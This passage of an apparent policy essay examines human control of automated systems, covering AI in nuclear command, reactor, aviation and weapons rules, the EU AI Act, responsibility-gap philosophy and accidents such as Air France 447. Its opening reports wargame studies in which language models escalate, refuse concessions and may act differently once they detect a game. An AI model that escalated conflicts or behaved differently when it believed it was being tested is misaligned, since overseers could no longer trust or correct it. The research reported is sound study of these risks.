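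The paper suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Twenty-one games are too few to show which explanation is right. The results also depend on the scale, the random accidents and the story the models received, and a model that detects it is in a game may act differently from one connected to real weapons.

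*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on details of the scenario. Neither study shows how likely a real launch is, but both are evidence against relying on a language model for advice in a crisis, since its advice may change with the wording of the question.

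### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The following month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty for violating that policy. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

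The UN General Assembly went further in late 2025, when it passed a non-binding resolution that called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The resolution covers whole systems as well as the decision to launch, so the American vote did not necessarily contradict the 2024 promise.

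Governments added little in 2026. India told the UN in October that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no pledge about AI in nuclear command. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

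The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. They would then have to convince one another that the safeguards exist. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check for automatic launch they would have to read some of a country's most secret software, which the country could change after they left. A demonstration in which two officers turn their keys would show only that the system has a manual setting, which the automatic Phalanx gun also has.

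Even if everyone kept a promise to leave launch decisions to people, the older danger of a false warning would remain. A false warning could persuade a president to order a launch, and that order would not break the promise.

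## Whom do the rules make responsible, and do they give that person control?

Rules for reactors, aircraft and weapons often name a responsible person but are vaguer about what that person needs to control the machine. A government's promise to leave nuclear launches to people, for example, doesn't guarantee those people time or reliable information.

A single test case makes the rules easier to compare. In it, the person named as responsible can see what the machine is about to do and has a switch that stops it. But she has only four seconds and can't see the machine's reasons, so she can't tell whether she should stop it.

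The table covers the main American rules, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) or in Pentagon policy. It also covers the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, and the European Union's AI Act.

| Rule | Who is named | Control required | Means guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US reactors: 10 CFR 50.54 | Licensed operators and the company | An operator at the controls at all times | Training and presence, but no minimum time |
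| New US reactors: 10 CFR Part 53 | Licensed operators and the company | Something able to refuse unsafe demands for power | A means of refusal, which may be a machine |
| US aircraft: 14 CFR 91.3 | The pilot in command | Final authority over the flight | None here, though design rules supply some |
| US launches: 14 CFR Part 450 | The company and its mission director | Approval before launch, and a way to end a dangerous flight | A highly reliable safety system where the danger is greatest |
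| US weapons: Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Training, clear displays and an off switch, but no minimum time |
| War crimes: Rome Statute, Article 28 | The commander | Effective control of the troops | None, but a commander without control is not liable under this article |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | People appointed by the system's user | Effective oversight | Enough understanding to oversee it, and a way to override or stop it |

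### Reactors

10 CFR 50.54 applies to the American power reactors running today. Only licensed operators may handle the controls, which are the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power. Whenever the reactor is running, one of them must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room. Workers may operate other equipment that could affect the power, but only with the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls.

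These conditions limit which people may move the rods but don't forbid a machine from doing it, and plants have used automatic rod control under them for decades. In the test case the operator is licensed and at her post, so the company complies even though she can't judge a rod movement in four seconds. The protection system has to protect the reactor during those seconds. British reactor designers have long followed a rule of thumb that operators should not have to act in the first 30 minutes after a fault, but 10 CFR 50.54 sets no minimum time before an operator must act.

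In 2026 the NRC added Part 53, a set of rules that owners of new plants can choose instead of the older ones. The NRC's *Part 53* lists remote operation, more flexible staffing and load following among the main changes. In load following, a reactor changes its output automatically in response to outside signals, for instance from a grid operator's computer. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the online text of the regulation, a plant may do this as long as at least one of these is "immediately capable of refusing demands" that could make its operation unsafe or that the state of its equipment rules out:

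1. an automatic protection system set to act earlier than the limits that otherwise count towards protecting the reactor
2. an automated control system
3. a licensed operator

Suppose a pump is out of service and the plant can safely produce only 60% of full power, but the grid's computer sends a demand for 80%. The operator in the test case can press "refuse", but she can't recognise within four seconds that she should unless she already knows how losing the pump affects the power limit. It is therefore doubtful that she is "immediately capable" of refusing unsafe demands.

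The owner doesn't need the operator to decide which of the grid's demands to refuse, because an automated control system is enough. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines automation as any device or system that partly or fully accomplishes a task, which covers both learned and programmed systems. As these provisions are worded, the same learned program could follow the grid's demands and decide which to refuse. The NRC would still have to approve the plant's design and could require a separate system. A protection system that acts early would be a better check. For example, it might step in at 103% power when the ordinary limit is 109%.

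Part 53 also gives the operator less control over other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Others no longer need her consent to operate it, as long as a licensed operator is monitoring the plant at the time, and during load following even that monitoring is not required. The plant's approved staffing plan may still assign someone to watch the screens. If she works from a remote site, though, she has less than four seconds to respond, because readings take time to reach her and her commands take time to reach the plant.

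The NRC reserves its lightest form of operator licence for plants it calls self-reliant because their design can deal with accidents without operators' help. Operators at these plants work under a general licence, which takes effect without an application to the NRC or a document in anyone's name. They can still handle the controls, and in an emergency they can approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if public safety requires it immediately and no permitted action would clearly be enough.

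This is reasonable if the design needs no human help, because no accident then depends on what someone does in four seconds. More depends on the engineers who have to show that it needs none. Part 53 drops the older requirement that safety functions survive the failure of any single component, and relies instead on risk assessment, layers of defence and monitoring. If a learned component matters to the risk assessment, the engineers need to know how often it fails. The NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts have conceded that no method exists to calculate that failure rate.

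### Pilots

14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and gives her "final authority" over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires.

This authority is over people and rules. It allows a pilot to refuse an air traffic controller's instruction, but it does not ensure that the aircraft responds to her controls. On Qantas Flight 72, Kevin Sullivan remained the final authority during the two seconds when his sidestick had no effect. The Lion Air pilots had the same kind of authority, but their aircraft's manual did not mention MCAS. Under 91.3, the pilot in the test case remains responsible however little time she has.

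A design rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.1302, provides some of the missing control. It requires equipment that the crew uses to behave predictably and unambiguously, as far as its behaviour matters to flying the aircraft, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. A learned controller that gave a pilot four seconds to respond and no way to predict what it would do next would probably fail this requirement. The engineers and officials who apply the rule before the pilot boards the aircraft are therefore her main protection.

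For small civil drones, the FAA makes the remote pilot responsible and requires that she be able to direct the drone well enough to obey the rules (14 CFR 107.19). She must also ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if she loses control of it. For longer flights beyond anyone's sight, the FAA proposed in August 2025 to move most of the responsibility from individual pilots to the companies that run the drones.

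### Launch companies

Under the US launch rules, 14 CFR Part 450, the company that holds the licence is responsible for public safety. It must appoint a mission director, who gives the final approval to proceed, and a safety official, who can check every aspect of the operation and take concerns directly to the director. Both can do most of their work before lift-off, when they have days or weeks to ask questions.

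The company needs a highly reliable flight safety system if a foreseeable failure could be expected to cause more than one casualty among the public for every hundred times it happened. The system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. If engineers relied on testing alone, they would need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

tests without a failure. In practice they also rely on design standards and analysis. A person can be part of the system but doesn't have to be, which is why SpaceX could replace the range safety officer with a unit on the rocket.

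The test case poses little difficulty here because the rules do not depend on anyone's judgement in the last four seconds. A company could use a learned policy for steering, but it would still have to meet the same standard for the separate system that ends the flight. If that system fails, the public knows which company to hold responsible, and the company had the time and authority to test it.

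### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy on autonomous weapons sets a much less exact standard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that a commander can exercise judgement over force without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding when, where and why to use it.

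The directive is more specific about the equipment, which must give operators a readily understandable display, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt for more input. "Relevant personnel" must be able to explain its technology, but they could be engineers in another country rather than the operator.

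A Phalanx crew in the test case could comply with all of this, because they judged the likely targets beforehand and know how to switch the gun off. A crew supervising a learned weapon could also formally comply, even if nobody could predict which objects the weapon would treat as targets. The directive requires realistic testing against an adaptive enemy to prevent this, but it does not set a failure rate or a minimum time for the operator.

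Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems for local defense of a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people, though they must still meet the other requirements. There is a good argument for the exemption, since nobody can approve each shot in such an attack, but it removes a layer of review from some of the weapons whose operators have the least time. The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," as Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense (2023).

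President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September. It is unclear from public sources whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum calls for controllable AI, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". It is more definite about suppliers, who must not be able to disable or alter a system that American forces depend on. It also holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken attacks.

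Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a quick rewrite would weaken the existing safeguards. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly forces, including those that started with a recommendation from targeting software. He also suggested that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would expel American forces.

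The military's doctrine is moving away from human approval of each action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an unpublished revision from April 2026 that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as a human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems in the doctrine.

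Congress may not make the standard any clearer. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but again does not describe what that judgement would look like. The bill would at least require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share test results with Congress.

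Whether a rule applies also depends on how it defines a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover an American program that only recommended targets, as Lavender reportedly did. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as part of the weapon system. Under that definition, a rule like the directive would cover the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described, though the phrase "appropriate levels" would still leave room to argue that 20 seconds was enough.

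### What a commander has to know

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes he did not order. Prosecutors have to show that troops under his effective control committed a crime, that he knew or "should have known" about it, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent it or have it punished. The standard of knowledge is higher for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

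"Should have known" is a demanding standard for a commander who never asks how his weapons work. If ten reports on his desk describe drones switching from military to civilian trucks, not having read them is no excuse. But Article 28 covers only crimes committed by people. If an operator locks onto a military truck and the drone switches to a civilian one, the operator probably committed no crime, because he did not intend to attack civilians, and the drone cannot commit one. The commander then has no subordinate's crime to answer for, even if he should have known the drone might switch targets.

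Prosecutors could charge him directly instead, but they would normally have to prove intent and knowledge. Suppose that the drone hits the wrong truck in 1% of attacks. If the commander orders 1,000 attacks, the chance that none of them goes wrong is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

He can be practically certain that some civilians will be hit over many attacks, yet expect each attack to go right. A court that considered each attack separately might well find that he lacked the necessary knowledge. Other courts have accepted less than knowledge. In 2003, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

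In the test case, a commander with four seconds has almost no measures within his power. Judges would have to consider what he could have done earlier, such as grounding the drones after the first reports. Judges sometimes take limits on a commander's power seriously. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the court, but it claims jurisdiction over crimes their citizens commit in member countries.

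### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own law. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, and a single objection can block a decision.

On 5 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text that could form the basis of new rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that human control and judgement are needed to comply with international law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* adds that the United States and Russia also removed a requirement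 for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

These deletions bear directly on the test case. A government could claim that an operator with four seconds and no explanation was exercising human control, and the text would give its critics little to cite against it. The earlier draft would have given them more. (The experts' text was not public when they adopted it, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, so these accounts of it come from campaigners and journalists.)

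The treaty's members then held a Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and RBC-Ukraine reports that they hoped to finish within a year. About 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

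The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to a binding treaty, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported in September. Diplomats told the Guardian, whose report RBC-Ukraine relays, that in November the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the discussion, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also favoured a non-binding agreement. Some delegates thought the existing laws of war were enough. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians, but they do not specify how much time or information a weapon's operator must have.

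The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews. This would handle the test case better than a rule that simply required human control. An operator doesn't need to see a machine's reasons at the last moment if its behaviour was predictable when she activated it, and a stop switch that she has four seconds to use is a poor substitute for that predictability.

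The conference gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

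### The EU's Article 14

The European Union already has a binding law that describes what a human overseer needs. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
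- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that whoever uses the system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A system that gave its overseer four seconds and no reasons would have trouble meeting Article 14, because she could stop it but could hardly interpret what it was doing. Its maker might answer that the article sets no minimum time and requires only that oversight measures suit the risk and context. Knowing about automation bias may not help the overseer much, since training in AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from a language model's errors.

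Most of these duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

Even then, Article 14 will apply to few of the machines that most need human oversight. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a drone that attacks a truck. Civil aviation keeps its own rules, but the Act requires the European Commission to take Article 14 and related requirements into account when it writes some of them, and EASA's draft specifications are part of that work. The aviation rules will therefore determine what form of human oversight an airliner's pilot gets.

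It is harder to tell how the Act treats nuclear plants. Its list of high-risk uses does not name them, but it includes safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the Act's general definition as adopted, a component counts if its failure would endanger people, which could cover a learned rod controller. The Act's introductory text is narrower, describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. A fire alarm fits that description, but a rod controller may not, because the plant uses it to hold its power steady. Its operator could therefore have no claim to the oversight that Article 14 describes.

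## Can anyone fairly be blamed when no one was in control?

A regulator can give an operator a duty, and a court can make her employer pay, but neither the duty nor the payment makes it fair to blame her. Fair blame is traditionally thought to require control over the result and knowledge of what an action might lead to (or fault for not knowing). An operator who has four seconds to act and can't see how the machine reached its output meets neither condition. The people who built the machine, bought it or ordered its use may meet both, but philosophers disagree about whether someone always does.

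### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly answer. He was a programmer who had moved into philosophy, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions in the light of them.
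2. A machine's manual tells the operator how it will behave. If it behaves that way, she is responsible for what she does with it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns in service, because its behaviour depends on what it meets there.
4. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer therefore has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

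Matthias compares the result to losing a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so if the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician and society bears the cost.

The third step is weaker if developers freeze the weights and test that version before installation, though tests reveal only part of what a neural network will do. Matthias goes too far in dismissing statistics. He says that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that doesn't rule out errors or settle who is responsible for them. But an airline that knows engines occasionally fail can fairly be blamed for flying across an ocean with only one engine, even though it can't know on which flight the engine will fail.

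The fifth step is doubtful for reactors. Matthias lists the computer that controls a nuclear plant among the machines too fast and complicated for people to supervise. But the Westinghouse rod controller uses one short formula. An owner who chooses to replace it with a learned policy can be held responsible for that choice.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He then looks for someone to try for the crime:

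1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army owes its enemies that much respect.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or if it has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is responsible if the weapon is merely unreliable, as artillery is. But if it really chooses its own targets, blaming him means punishing him for a decision he did not control.
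4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their officers don't fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame.

He accepts that the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of this kind. A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot selected doesn't raise one either, because the pilot is in much the same position as an artillery crew. His argument needs a weapon that acts for reasons of its own, and nobody has publicly shown one. He also remarks in passing that an officer may have the final say and still depend on an AI system for information about the target, so someone has to answer for that information as well. This remark applies better today than his main argument does, because the Israeli officers who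 described Lavender were in this position 17 years later.

### Blame for an earlier decision

The Cambridge handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that a lack of control creates a gap in responsibility. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, even if he can't know which civilians or when.

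This is a good reply to the idea that someone must have control at the time of the harm, but it does not show that the earlier decision was wrong. Every driver runs some risk of hitting a cyclist, and people don't blame careful drivers for taking that risk. Suppose a power company replaces a controller that forces four needless shutdowns a year with a learned one that forces one. The company can foresee that shutdown and has accepted it, but is hardly to blame for it. If this is a responsibility gap, then there is also one when a well-made pump wears out early.

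The chapter accepts that there may be a real gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. Everyone can foresee that a controller may make a mistake, but perhaps nobody thought it might misread a new type of sensor. It is fairer to ask whether a competent engineer would have tested for that error.

I also disagree with the chapter's claim that the most obvious culprit is the commander, or the occupant of a self-driving car. If responsibility depends on knowledge, the car's manufacturer should often be blamed before the occupant, because the manufacturer has the test results. A reactor operator has an even better defence than the occupant, since she did not choose the controller.

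### Responsibility shared among many people

Sparrow considers the programmer and the commander separately. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that a military chain of command already solves the problem of whom to blame by dividing responsibility among many people. One officer sets the rules for using a weapon, another accepts its test results and a third orders the attack, so each can be held responsible for their part in the outcome.

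An organisation can also be at fault when none of its members is. Suppose that five engineering teams each accept a fault with a 1% chance of causing an accident over a plant's life, and that each team's own limit is 1%. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If the company promised the regulator a risk below 2%, it has broken its promise even though every team kept within its limit. The company had all five figures and could have added them up. A manager may be to blame if that was her job, or the directors may be to blame if it was nobody's job.

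Several people can be to blame for an accident even when it is hard to say how much blame each one bears. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes this point with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep when he should have closed the doors, nobody checked them, and the designers had given the captain no light to show that they were open.

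Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps that the usual argument treats as one. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the harm to those it affected, no official who can explain it to the public, or nobody who takes on the duty to prevent it. An institution can often fill the last three gaps even when nobody can fairly be blamed. For example, a power company can still release its logs, answer questions and give an engineer the job of preventing a repeat.

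Matthias has since turned his attention to institutions, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. This suggests a different problem, in which someone is responsible but too powerful to hold to account.

### Are some gaps welcome?

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, has argued on both sides. In 2016 he warned that people want to see someone punished for serious harm, and might lose trust in the law if a robot's actions left nobody to punish. In 2022 he argued that some gaps in responsibility may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses may suffer for it long afterwards. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden.

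A range safety officer may have to destroy a rocket with a crew aboard because it is heading for a town. If an automatic unit does it, no officer has to live with having pressed the button. But engineers decided beforehand which lines a rocket must not cross and what the unit should do if one did, so they made the tragic choice in a general form. That choice may be easier to bear because they had more time and did not know who would die. Danaher's argument applies only to truly tragic dilemmas. An army that attacks the wrong truck because it skipped a test has made an ordinary mistake, though it has an incentive to call the mistake a tragedy.

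Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, is more sceptical about blame in general. She accepts that responsibility gaps arise where AI is used, but does not think they are unique to AI or caused by it. She also doubts that the practice of blame is worth protecting, because it does harm and other methods can achieve its useful aims. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly suggests that a programmer can stop the same thing happening again by repairing the system, and that a funeral can honour a victim without anyone being punished.

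Aviation gives this view some support. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes, and the FAA generally does not penalise unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Pilots who feared punishment would presumably report less. But Sparrow thinks relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, and repairing the machine doesn't provide that information.

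### Meaningful human control

Engineers may be able to avoid some gaps by designing systems for which somebody can always answer. Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" for this aim, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to give it a precise meaning. They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who think a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

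- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing.** Its actions can be traced to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and operation, who understands what it can do and accepts that he or she may have to answer for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the controls. A reactor's ordinary protection system can meet both, because it drops the control rods in the situations its engineers intended, and they understand why it does so. Giving an operator a stop switch and four seconds to use it does not guarantee that either condition is met.

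In a hypothetical case, a power station uses a learned policy to move its control rods. One January evening, when the grid is short of electricity, a technician replaces a worn temperature sensor with a newer model that responds faster. The policy was trained only on readings from the slower type. It responds to the quick changes as if a disturbance were starting, moving the rods back and forth until power passes a limit and the protection system shuts the reactor down. Nothing else is wrong with the plant. About 200,000 homes lose electricity for an hour.

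The system passes the tracking test for some reasons but not others. People wanted the reactor to be safe, and the plant as a whole responded to that reason, because the protection system stopped the reactor at the limit. They also wanted the reactor to keep running that evening if it safely could. But the policy's reward counted temperature errors and rod movements, not homes without power, so the policy would have done the same on a mild night with electricity to spare. It also failed to respond to the change of sensor, which its owner would have considered important.

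For the tracing test, an investigator could ask the same two questions about each person involved:

| Person | Understood that a new sensor could confuse the policy? | Could have prevented the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | No | Only within a few seconds |
| Technician | No, the instructions treated both sensors as equivalent | Yes, with a warning |
| Developer | Yes, she knew which sensor the training used | Yes, by stating the limit in the manual |
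| Chief engineer who approved the policy | Only if the developer told him | Yes, by requiring a new test |

If the developer stated the limit and the chief engineer accepted it without changing the technician's instructions, the shutdown traces back to the chief engineer. If the developer had left and nobody at either company knew which sensor the training used, the system fails the test. Even then, the directors may be to blame for running a reactor with a controller that nobody understood.

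The theory leaves difficult questions open. The owner may care most about revenue, the grid operator about supply and the neighbours about caution, and a controller can't always satisfy all three. It is also unclear how much a person must understand. For example, the chief engineer might know how often the policy fails without knowing why. Checking that a network tracks human reasons in every situation is at least as hard as testing it for every other kind of failure. The two conditions are probably most useful before installation, when a company can fill in a table like this one and find no entries in the "yes" column.

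### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people may blame someone who had little control even though others had more. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She describes public perceptions, mainly in America, rather than legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence official reports and the law.

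Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, but she also describes a case in which people blamed the manufacturer instead. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine gave a dose while indicating that it had not. The accidents came to light slowly, the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the machine had plainly not done what its designers intended. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed if an accident is sudden and public, the machine works as designed, and the operator appears able to step in.

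#### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it flew into a region of ice crystals. The accident developed in five steps:

1. Ice blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed.
2. The autopilot switched off, and the flight computers changed to a mode without their normal protection against a stall.
3. One of the two pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. He needed to lower the nose.
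4. The other pilot tried to take over, but the two sticks don't move together, so neither man could feel what the other was doing.
5. The nose was so high relative to the airflow that the computers rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had done the wrong thing.

The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board. In their final report in 2012, French investigators criticised the crew's response, but also the training and the way the aircraft presented information. According to Elish, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about icing in these tubes and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

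Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it switches off when it should and gives the pilot the required time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed.

In April 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over a 2009 plane crash. It found that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. They were still civilly liable, according to *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026), so they could owe compensation without being guilty of a crime.

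On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeal court reversed the acquittals of Air France and Airbus and convicted them of manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. According to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026), prosecutors had argued that Airbus underestimated the danger and told airlines too little about it, and that Air France trained its crews badly. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, for a combined total of less than €2,000 per person killed. Both companies said they would appeal, so the convictions may not be final.

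The news coverage fits Elish's thesis, as does the companies' defence, which blamed pilot error. The appeal ruling goes against it, but came almost 17 years after the crash. "Solely and entirely" also seems too strong, since Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. A mistake is still the pilot's even if bad training can explain it and make it more forgivable.

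#### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel as safety driver. The NTSB's final report of 2019 reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle |
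| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changed its classification several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle again, recognised that it would hit her, and began a deliberate one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians away from a crossing. They added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. They had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

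The delay left Vasquez 0.2 seconds after the alert, which is too short for anyone to react. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The car was moving at about 19 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

19 × 1.5 + 19² / (2 × 7) ≈ 54 metres

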